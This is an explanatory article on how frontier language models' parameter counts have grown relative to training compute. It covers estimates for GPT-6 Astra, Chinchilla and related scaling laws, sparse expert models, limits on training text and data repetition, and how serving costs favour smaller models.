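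The figure for GPT-4's compute is an estimate too. According to Transformer, leaked data suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

GPT-6 Astra now has the highest training compute figure in Epoch AI's database. Our World in Data, which republishes the database, reported it in December 2026 as about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, the previous record holder. The figure covers all of training, including the stages after pretraining.

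A rough calculation supports the estimate. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its largest training run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each GPU sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, 100,000 of them would need 109 days to reach the estimated compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says leading models train for more than 100 days, so 109 days would be a normal length.

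The estimate could still be far from the true value. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI gives each entry a 90% range, from a factor of 3 either way for confident estimates to a factor of 31 for speculative ones. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest. The seven highest entries are models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so if Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with more compute than Astra, the database wouldn't show it.

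Compute also fell when OpenAI trained GPT-5 in 2025 with less than it had used for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* points out that this applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. Epoch AI also expected GPT-6 to need at least as much training compute as GPT-4.5, and Astra bore this out.

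### Growth from different starting points

The growth rate between two models depends heavily on which two are compared. The next table gives growth rates for three starting points and two end points. Sizes are total parameter counts. Astra is the more recent end point, but its size comes from leaks. Grok 4 is a year older, and its size comes from the founder of the company that made it.

| From | To | Size | Size per year | Compute | Compute per year |
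|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 57x | 1.9x | 3,000x | 3.6x |
| Switch Transformer | GPT-6 Astra | 6x | 1.4x | 11,000x | 5.2x |
| GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | 5.6x | 1.6x | 47x | 3.0x |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 17x | 1.7x | 1,600x | 4.2x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 1.7x | 1.2x | 25x | 4.0x |

Compute grew faster than model size in every row of the table. The gap is widest when measured from the Switch Transformer, because that model had a very large total parameter count for the little compute it used. It is a poor starting point for a history of frontier products.

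From GPT-3 to Astra, compute grew 3.6-fold a year, below Epoch AI's fivefold trend. This is probably because GPT-3 used far more compute than other models in 2020. Epoch AI fits its trend to the top five models, so the trend starts from a lower level of compute than GPT-3's.

Compute has grown more slowly still since GPT-4, at threefold a year. If it had kept quadrupling every year, a model released at the same time as Astra would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than two and a half times the estimate for Astra. If that estimate is off by a factor of three, yearly growth since GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2.2- to 4.2-fold. At the bottom of that range, compute would have grown only modestly faster than size, which grew 1.6-fold a year if the leaks are right. But if Astra has 5 trillion parameters rather than 10 trillion, size grew by only about a third each year.

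The lag is much larger when measured from GPT-4 to Grok 4, with compute growing by a factor of 25 and parameters by a factor of 1.7. In mid-2025, model size therefore appeared to have almost stopped growing. The apparent recovery since then depends mostly on the unconfirmed 10-trillion-parameter figures for Astra and Mythos.

### Active parameters

Total parameters have grown faster than active ones because sparse models have replaced dense ones. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have fewer active parameters than GPT-3, from 2020, but 9 to 16 times as many total parameters. Among the models in the first table whose sizes are published, PaLM, from 2022, has the most active parameters, at 540 billion.

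If Astra has 10 trillion parameters in total and a total-to-active ratio similar to those of the same three models, 25 to 33, about 300 to 400 billion are active. That would be roughly twice GPT-3's count, or growth of 9 to 14% a year, while compute grew 3,000-fold. It would also be between a tenth and a half more than the 280 billion reported for GPT-4, three and a half years earlier. OpenAI may well use a different ratio, but even a trillion active parameters would be less than six times GPT-3's count.

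The result therefore depends on which parameters are counted. If the leaked figure is right, total parameters have grown about 57-fold since GPT-3, which is close to 55, the square root of the growth in compute. Active parameters have barely doubled under the assumptions above. Much of the additional compute has gone into training on more text. Stanford HAI reports tens of trillions of training tokens for recent leading models, about a hundred times as many as for GPT-3.

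### Published sizes and Omdia's 5%

The slowest growth figure comes from the market research firm Omdia, which found that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown by only around 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported the finding in April, and BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) carries Omdia's press release from May. Omdia thinks the rise of AI agents explains much of the slowdown.

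The press release names no models and describes no method, but Omdia's starting point was probably a sparse research model from 2021, such as the Switch Transformer. Two jumps fit "more than 100-fold": GPT-2 to GPT-3, a factor of 117, and Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 to the Switch Transformer, a factor of about 145. Growth of 5% a year for five years adds 28%, which would bring GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to only 224 billion in 2026, far below the totals of today's large models. The same growth would bring the Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion to 2 trillion, which is close to the largest published totals.

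If so, the 5% is accurate for what it measures but is of little use for judging the models most people use. Growth to 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos in April 2026 would be about 42% a year if measured from the Switch Transformer, but zero if measured from M6-10T.

Counting only published sizes lowers the growth rate further. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's database as of February 2026, found that reported parameter counts had stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. It warns that this probably understates the real growth, because the data lacks the most compute-intensive closed models. The models that remain are mostly open-weight, and their developers generally have less compute. The February data also did not yet include Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

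## How much larger should a model get when training compute grows?

The slower growth in parameter counts is partly deliberate. Since 2022, the standard advice to developers has been to increase a model's size more slowly than its training compute. This advice comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error, called the loss, from its number of parameters and training tokens. Researchers fit these formulas to many small training runs, then use them to estimate the best, or compute-optimal, model size for a large run.

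### The 2020 law put most compute into size

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.73, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should use about five times the parameters but only about twice the tokens.

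Developers acted accordingly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model of early 2022, with 530 billion parameters on only 270 billion tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that their scaling law had to fail at some point, because it had training data grow so slowly with compute that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the lowest loss achievable with that much data. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which was already close to that point.

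### Chinchilla against Gopher

At Google DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best size in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power of 0.50.
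- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size within each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. The exponent was 0.49.
- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, which gave an exponent of 0.46.

The formula in the third method has three parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model can reach. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. The best number of parameters for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power of β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, this power is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

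All three methods implied that DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher, was far too large for its compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Gopher. Both runs took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60%. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench.

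This was only one comparison at large scale, and the models differed slightly in their optimiser and in how they split text into tokens. But a model a quarter of Gopher's size clearly outperformed it and took much less compute to run.

The third method later turned out to contain errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got significantly different parameters, including a β of 0.37 instead of 0.28. With α left at 0.34, this raises the exponent for size from about 0.46 to 0.52, closer to the results of the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against other perturbations and also found that its guidance held up.

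### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through training, before the rate had come down. This made short training look worse than it is. Smaller models trained for longer then seemed best at small budgets, so the best size appeared to rise more steeply as budgets grew.

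Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point instead to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters, which left out the embedding table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table makes up a large share of a small model's parameters. With their 50,257-token vocabulary, a model with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in the table. A model the size of GPT-2 has 1.47 billion in its layers and only 80 million in the table. From the smaller model to the larger one, the count without embeddings grows 59-fold, but the full count grows only 31-fold. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were small enough for this difference to matter.

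*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) describes a third account, in which Porian and colleagues attribute the 0.73 exponent to the compute used by the model's last layer, the warm-up at the start of training, and settings that were not tuned for each model size. Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributed. But in all three accounts the exponent results from the experimental set-up, and none gives a reason to use it for large models.

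### The square-root rule

If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. Call it *r*. A model with N parameters then trains on *r*N tokens, and the 6-FLOP rule gives:

compute = 6 × N × *r*N = 6*r*N²

N = √(compute / 6*r*)

Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed, model size therefore grows with the square root of compute. Chinchilla used about 20 tokens per parameter and 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives about 69.5 billion parameters for that budget, close to its actual 70 billion.

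Meta's report on its Llama 3 models put the best ratio for a dense model at about 40 training tokens per parameter, at a compute of roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that ratio, a dense model trained with GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 2 trillion parameters and be trained on 79 trillion tokens. It would be only 11 times the size of GPT-3, despite using 3,000 times the compute.

The next table shows how much the choice of rule matters at Astra's compute. The first row starts from GPT-3 and applies the 2020 exponent.

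| Rule for a dense model | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, starting from GPT-3 | 60 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| GPT-3's ratio, 1.7 tokens per parameter | 9.6 trillion | 16 trillion |
| Chinchilla's ratio, 20 | 2.8 trillion | 56 trillion |
| Llama 3's ratio, 40 | 2 trillion | 79 trillion |

The last figure is so much smaller than the first for two reasons. The lower exponent keeps slowing growth for as long as compute increases. The move from 1.7 tokens per parameter to 40 cuts the best model size almost fivefold at any given compute, but this reduction happens only once.

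Erdil lists this one-time shift among the reasons leading models shrank after GPT-4. But leaked figures suggest that OpenAI had already made the shift when it trained GPT-4. With 280 billion active parameters and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 would have trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, or 45 per active parameter. If those figures are right, the fall in model size in 2023 and 2024 needs another explanation, such as deliberate overtraining.

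### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

We can roughly test the square-root rule by comparing GPT-4 and Astra. N in the formula is the number of active parameters, while the figures most often reported are totals. But if two models have the same ratio of total to active parameters, their totals should also scale with the square root of compute.

Training compute rose about 45-fold from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶. If parameters grow with the square root of compute, they should have increased 6.7-fold, from GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion to about 12 trillion. The unconfirmed figure for Astra is 10 trillion, or 5.6 times GPT-4's size. If these numbers are right, then after several years of smaller models, OpenAI has ended up close to the total size the scaling law predicts.

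These inputs are uncertain, though. If the estimate of Astra's compute is off by a factor of three, the predicted size could be anywhere from 7 to 21 trillion parameters. The scaling laws also describe only pretraining. If half of the compute went into RL training, the prediction falls to 8.5 trillion, and Astra would be slightly larger than expected. The comparison depends most on the leaked size. If Astra has only 5 trillion parameters, it would be less than half the predicted size, and we would again need to explain why it is so small.

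Grok 4 fits the rule less well. It used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, so the rule predicts nearly 9 trillion parameters, but Musk's figure is 3 trillion. Grok 4 has the same base model as Grok 3, so the extra compute xAI spent on it could not have made it larger, which explains part of the shortfall.

Active parameters are a stricter test. At 40 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 296 billion for GPT-4, close to the leaked figure of 280 billion. For Astra it gives 2 trillion, a fifth of the reported total. Astra is very unlikely to be a dense model with 10 trillion parameters, because Hoffmann and colleagues projected that training one would take 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 14 times Astra's compute.

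If Astra were instead as sparse as the largest Chinese open models, it would have 300 to 400 billion active parameters, far below 2 trillion. Spending all its compute on pretraining would then have required 390 to 520 trillion tokens, whereas recent leading models have trained on tens of trillions. So either Astra is less sparse than those models, or much of its compute went into something other than pretraining. Either way, the best number of active parameters for Astra is probably somewhat below 2 trillion, because sparse models do best with more tokens per active parameter than dense ones.

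### Does the best ratio rise with compute?

The square-root rule assumes that the best number of tokens per parameter, *r*, is the same at every scale. If *r* rises with compute, model size should grow more slowly than the square root of compute. If *r* grows as compute to the power of *m*, the formula implies that N grows as compute to the power of (1 − *m*)/2.

Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and Llama 3's 40 could be two points on such a trend. Llama 3 used 66 times as much compute as Chinchilla and twice as many tokens per parameter, so *m* would be about 0.17 and size would grow as compute to the power of 0.42. At Astra's compute, the trend gives 68 tokens per parameter and a dense model of 1.5 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion. But DeepMind and Meta used different data and designs, which alone could explain the doubling.

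Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make the main case for a rising ratio in *Predictable Scale*. They trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on H100 chips, and proposed a law called Farseer. In the Chinchilla formula, extra data helps a large model exactly as much as a small one, whereas in Farseer the benefit can depend on the model's size. On test runs outside the range used for fitting, including one with a 25-billion-parameter model, Farseer's average error was 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the Chinchilla formula.

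According to Farseer, 20 tokens per parameter is about right at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, and the best ratio rises steadily with compute from there. Li and colleagues note that recent Llama and Qwen models used higher ratios, but this is weak support because developers also overtrain models on purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues' own data offers some support, since their curve of best model size against compute bent slightly downwards at the highest compute. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

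Other researchers have since drawn different conclusions from the Farseer runs. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that α and β are both one third for general mathematical reasons, which makes the best ratio constant. Both the Chinchilla and Farseer data fit these values well. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026) added a single exponent to the Chinchilla formula to link the effects of size and data, and found that the best ratio in the Farseer runs falls as compute grows, with *m* at about −0.11. Two estimates from the measured losses that assumed no scaling law gave −0.14 and −0.15.

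Videau and colleagues then fitted the same formula to Meta's own training runs and found the opposite, that the best ratio rises, with *m* at about 0.07. They concluded that the direction depends on the data and the model design, and added that training settings can also shift it. The way a model splits text into tokens affects the ratio too. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best ratio of data to parameters stays close to constant across compute budgets when the data is measured in bytes, so a model with longer tokens needs fewer of them.

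Estimates disagree partly because loss changes little near the best model size. With Liu and Gore's exponents, halving a model's size and doubling its training tokens raises the reducible loss (the part above the floor) by only about 3%, so small measurement errors can greatly change the estimated best size. The fitted law can also shift substantially with the token-to-parameter ratios included, as it did in a survey of more than 50 studies cited by Kricheli and colleagues. They also show that experiments using a single ratio can't reliably separate the effect of size from that of data. Chinchilla's runs covered a wide range of ratios and pass their test for this problem.

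The Farseer claim is therefore unproven, and a roughly constant ratio remains the better default. The dispute also affects the test of Astra less than the uncertainty about Astra's compute does. The predicted total size is about 10.5 trillion parameters using *m* from Meta's runs, and 16 trillion using the steepest fall measured in the Farseer runs. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the evidence, since Astra used over 200,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the main Farseer grid.

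## How do sparse models and limited data change the best size?

The square-root rule applies to active parameters and assumes that a model never trains on the same text twice. Total parameters can grow faster than the rule predicts if developers add experts that are inactive for most tokens, or if they run out of new text and use compute for a larger model instead of more tokens.

### How much extra experts help

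In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple trained models with five compute budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the share of experts that are idle for each token from zero to 98%. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity rose, the best total parameter count went up and the best active parameter count went down. The idle experts add capacity, so a model needs fewer active parameters, and the compute this saves can go into training on more tokens.

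Nesov estimates from the paper's charts that a model with a total-to-active parameter ratio of 8 performs like a dense model trained with about three times the compute, and that a ratio of 30 is worth about six times. On this reading, the best number of tokens per active parameter rises by the same factors. Abnar and colleagues don't state these multipliers, but the formula they fitted to their runs gives different ones. At 10²¹ FLOP, ratios of 8 and 30 are worth about 5 and 13 times the compute, while the best number of tokens per active parameter rises only 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold.

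A newer formula, which Sarkar, Tang and Zha present in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), comes closer to Nesov's reading. They fitted it to about 150 sparse training runs at Amazon, with up to 79 billion total parameters. At 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula implies that the same two ratios are worth about 4 and 7 times the compute and raise the best number of tokens 3.6- and 7.5-fold. Most of the Amazon runs were very sparse, so the comparison with a dense model is an extrapolation. Nesov's factors of three and six are still reasonable round numbers for the relative effect of sparsity.

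Developers can't use either formula directly to choose the size of a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra's compute is roughly a million times that of the training runs the formulas are based on. Extrapolated that far, both formulas give fewer than three training tokens per active parameter, a ratio no developer would seriously consider.

### A sparse model with GPT-6 Astra's compute

Nesov therefore starts from Llama 3's 40 tokens per parameter for a dense model and multiplies by three, which gives 120 tokens per active parameter at a ratio of 8. With Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the square-root formula gives:

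active parameters = √(9.4 × 10²⁶ / (6 × 120)) ≈ 1.1 trillion

The total is eight times as many, or about 9 trillion.

| Total-to-active ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 40 | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 79 trillion |
| 8 | 120 | 1.1 trillion | 9 trillion | 137 trillion |
| 30 | 240 | 0.8 trillion | 24 trillion | 194 trillion |

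The disputed multipliers have a limited effect on the best size, because size depends on the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. At a ratio of 8, the Apple formula's multiplier of 1.8 gives 12 trillion total parameters, and the Amazon formula's multiplier of 3.6 gives 8 trillion.

Astra's leaked size of 10 trillion parameters is within that range. If the leak is right and nearly all of the compute went into pretraining, Astra's size would be compute-optimal at a ratio of about 9. If half of the compute went into RL training, the ratio would be about 15.

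Raising the ratio of total to active parameters greatly increases the best total size. At a fixed compute budget, going from a dense model to a ratio of 8 multiplies the best total by 4.6, and going from 8 to 30 multiplies it by another 2.6. Once the ratio stops rising, the best total goes back to growing with the square root of compute. GPT-4 already had a ratio of about 6, according to the leaked figures, so OpenAI may have made most of the first increase by 2023.

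### Ratios in practice

Sparser models need more memory and more communication between chips. If FLOP were the only constraint, developers would make their models as sparse as they could. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, the sparsest design they considered took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one. They then searched for the design with the lowest predicted loss for a fixed number of chip-hours. The best designs left 91.5% to 96.3% of the parameters idle, a total-to-active ratio of about 12 to 27, and the ratio didn't rise steadily as the budget grew. They assumed servers of eight chips, and higher ratios would probably add less time per FLOP on racks that link 72 chips.

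Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro have ratios of 25 to 33, at or just above the top of that range. Nesov's explanation is that Chinese developers either lack the compute to train models with more active parameters or can't afford to serve them, so they fill the memory of their serving hardware with experts instead.

Kimi K3's numbers fit this explanation. At 240 tokens per active parameter, training a model with its 104 billion active parameters would take about 25 trillion tokens and 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less compute than the estimate for GPT-4. With a ratio of total to active parameters of 8, the same compute would suit a model with 147 billion active parameters but only 1.2 trillion in total. Moonshot AI hasn't disclosed Kimi K3's training compute, and it may well have trained the model for longer.

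If memory limits a model's total size, a developer with more compute has reason to choose a lower ratio of total to active parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that for a fixed total size, the best sparsity falls as the training budget grows. They also found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same pretraining loss, possibly because sparser models do less computation per token.

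Outsiders disagree about how sparse the leading closed models are. Nesov assumes a ratio of total to active parameters of about 8 through 2027, partly because current hardware would be too slow at serving a model with over a trillion active parameters and 30 times as many in total. One critic had expected higher ratios but later found lower ones plausible for models that are short of data, and said that nobody outside the labs knows how much data they have. The Amazon results suggest a ratio above 8, though they come from much smaller models. A range of 8 to 15 would fit the leaked size of Astra.

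### How much text is there?

Sparse models need more training text, but according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Nesov assumes that a developer can collect up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. At 120 tokens per active parameter, a model would need all 200 trillion at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Astra's compute. At 240 tokens per active parameter, it would need them all at 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what Astra used.

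Whether 200 trillion tokens is realistic depends on how selective the developer is. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a public collection of web pages that holds 280 trillion raw tokens. The collection's strict quality filter keeps 2.4% of them, or about 7 trillion. To get 100 trillion tokens from such a collection, a developer would have to keep more than a third of it. Books, code and private data would help, but 200 trillion looks optimistic for high-quality material.

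A developer with more compute can also increase the supply of training data by loosening the filter. When Jha and colleagues trained small models, one pass over unfiltered pages gave better results than 32 passes over the strictly filtered ones. They expect that an intermediate filter, with some repetition, would do better than either.

### Repeating the text

The standard study of repetition is by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model four times over on 44 billion tokens and another once on 178 billion. The first ended with a loss only 0.5% higher. They summarised the declining value of repeated text in a formula, where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first:

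effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

By this formula, four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times as much new text.

These were dense models, and sparse ones seem to tolerate less repetition. Jha and colleagues compared dense and sparse models with equal numbers of active parameters, from 80 million to 1 billion, and the same total number of training tokens. At the smallest size, the dense model could repeat its data eight times with little harm. The sparse models' performance began to decline at four passes, and at 32 they did worse than the dense one. The damage depended on total parameters, which fits the idea that idle experts give the model more room to memorise the training text. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts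 of the network during training, removed much of the damage.

*When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports the opposite, that sparsity delays the point at which repeating data stops helping. The two results may be compatible. Jha and colleagues' sparser models had more total parameters, whereas *When Data Is Scarce* describes its models by their "dense-equivalent" size. If it compared models with equal totals, its sparser models had fewer active parameters, and smaller models generally overfit less.

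If OpenAI had only 50 trillion good tokens and wanted to train Astra on 137 trillion, it could reach that total with fewer than three passes over the data. That much repetition does little harm, even to a sparse model. A shortage of text is therefore not a strong reason to expect Astra to be larger than the table above suggests.

### Repeating or enlarging

At higher compute, Nesov splits the data shortfall equally between repeating data and enlarging the model. If a model needs four times as many tokens as exist, the developer makes two passes over the data and doubles the active parameters. Total compute stays the same because the model is twice as large and trains on half as many tokens as planned.

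Under this rule, models grow much faster once the text runs out. The shortfall grows with the square root of compute, and the rule multiplies model size by the square root of the shortfall. Active parameters then grow as compute to the power of 0.75 instead of 0.5, so ten times the compute brings 5.6 times the parameters instead of 3.2.

The next table shows the results of applying different rules to a model with ten times Astra's compute, 200 trillion unique tokens and eight times as many total parameters as active ones. With enough unique data, the model would train on 434 trillion tokens.

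| Response to the shortage | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (unlimited text) | 3.6 trillion | 29 trillion | 1 |
| Repeat only | 3.6 trillion | 29 trillion | 2.2 |
| Split equally (Nesov) | 5.3 trillion | 43 trillion | 1.5 |
| Enlarge only | 7.8 trillion | 63 trillion | 1 |

As loose support for the equal split, Nesov cites a May 2026 paper, probably *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026). That paper adds an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the number of extra passes over the data times the parameters per unique token. It grows faster than the benefit of repetition, so beyond some budget the best plan is a larger model with fewer passes.

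Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the reverse, a smaller model with more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants in the earlier study, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and explained only 71% of the variation in the earlier study's single-pass results. Constants fitted to the earlier study's own runs explain 99%, and with them the two analyses agree.

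Lovelace and colleagues also trained models sized by their law, so the equal split can be tested. In three cases, following the ordinary Chinchilla formula would have meant 12, 8 and 10 passes over the data. An equal split would make the models 3.5, 2.8 and 3.2 times larger than under that formula. The models trained under the new law were 2.5, 1.8 and 3.1 times larger, and they beat the designs from both older formulas. Only the third case matches an equal split. In the other two, repeating data covered more of the shortfall than enlarging the model did.

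Better training methods shift the best design further towards repeating data. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the recommended design changed from 3 billion parameters and two passes over the data to 1 billion parameters and six passes, and the smaller model predicted text better.

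*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) gives the strongest evidence against an equal split. Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the text. When text was limited, the best models used 16 to 24 training tokens per parameter, compared with 25 when it was unlimited. Repetition therefore made up for nearly all of the shortfall, and the best model was at most a quarter larger than it would be without a shortage. After five or six passes, extra compute stopped helping within the range they tested, and they think further gains would have to come from larger models.

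The exact choice made very little difference to quality before that point. Treating repeated text as if it were new led to models up to a fifth smaller than the best size, but raised the loss by no more than 0.002 bits per byte. A developer who also pays to run the model would have good reason to choose the smaller one. The price of data can matter too. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) derives a rule that favors smaller datasets and more passes as data becomes more expensive.

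If the next few models face moderate data shortages, the equal split therefore probably overstates how much larger they should be. It is more plausible when the alternative is five or more passes over the data. All of these tests used small models, and none of the three studies of how to divide the shortfall used sparse ones.

Developers can also save data in a sparse model by lowering the ratio of total to active parameters. With ten times Astra's compute, lowering the ratio from 30 to 8 reduces the training tokens needed from 613 trillion to 434 trillion, and the total parameters from 77 trillion to 29 trillion. A shortage of text could therefore lead developers to use more active parameters but far fewer in total.

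## Why does a large number of users favour smaller models?

The scaling laws described so far count only training compute, so the model size they recommend is best only if the model is never used. Each token a model reads or writes for a user takes another 2 FLOP per active parameter. A developer who expects heavy use can therefore save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text. *LLaMA* (2023) made this argument for Meta's first open models, preferring the model that is fastest to run, at a given level of performance, over the one that is fastest to train.

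### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a problem with a definite answer. They fix the quality of the model, measured by its loss, and look for the number of parameters (N) that minimises

total compute = 6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × served tokens

Served tokens are all the input and output tokens the model processes for users over its lifetime. Hoffmann and colleagues had asked the reverse question, how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training compute. Shrinking a model below the compute-optimal size raises the first term, training compute, because the smaller model needs many more training tokens to reach the same loss. It lowers the second term, the compute for serving users, in proportion to N. Sardana and colleagues found the balance numerically because the equation has no closed-form solution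 once served tokens are included.

A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model instead. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%. The best size barely changes if the model will serve far fewer tokens than it was trained on.

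The case for a smaller model can be stronger when measured in money instead of FLOP. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text. For a model of Chinchilla's quality serving 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal design needs only 1.3% more FLOP than the design that needs the least, but under these assumptions it costs 36% more than the cheapest design. The 1% figure applies when chips process only a few requests at once, so the difference between the two percentages is probably smaller for a popular model.

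Parameter count is also an imperfect guide to running cost. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) reports tests in which a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters generated text faster than a newer one with 0.6 billion, because their designs differed.

### Halving Chinchilla

Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' original coefficients, which contained errors. The corrected version in *Chinchilla Scaling* is:

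loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term 0.0752. Halving the parameters raises the first term to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall to 0.0530, which takes about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 2.6 times as many.

Training a model with half the parameters on 2.6 times the tokens takes 30% more compute, an extra 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The smaller model then saves 70 billion FLOP on every token it serves, which offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. With the original coefficients, the smaller model would have taken 8% less compute to train, because the best ratio under that fit was around 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

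A second halving, to 17.5 billion parameters, would take much more training compute than the first. The model would need about 29 trillion training tokens and 5.2 times Chinchilla's training compute. It would use less total compute than the 35-billion-parameter version only after serving about 66 trillion tokens. Below roughly 11 billion parameters, no amount of training data is enough to match Chinchilla's loss, because the parameter term alone exceeds the sum allowed for the parameter and data terms.

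The next table applies the corrected fit to different levels of use. Every model in it has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla.

| Served tokens | Best size | Training tokens | Total compute saved compared with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 58 billion | 1.7 trillion | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 35 billion | 3.7 trillion | 26% |
| 100 trillion | 21 billion | 13 trillion | 60% |
| 1,000 trillion | 16 billion | 57 trillion | 74% |

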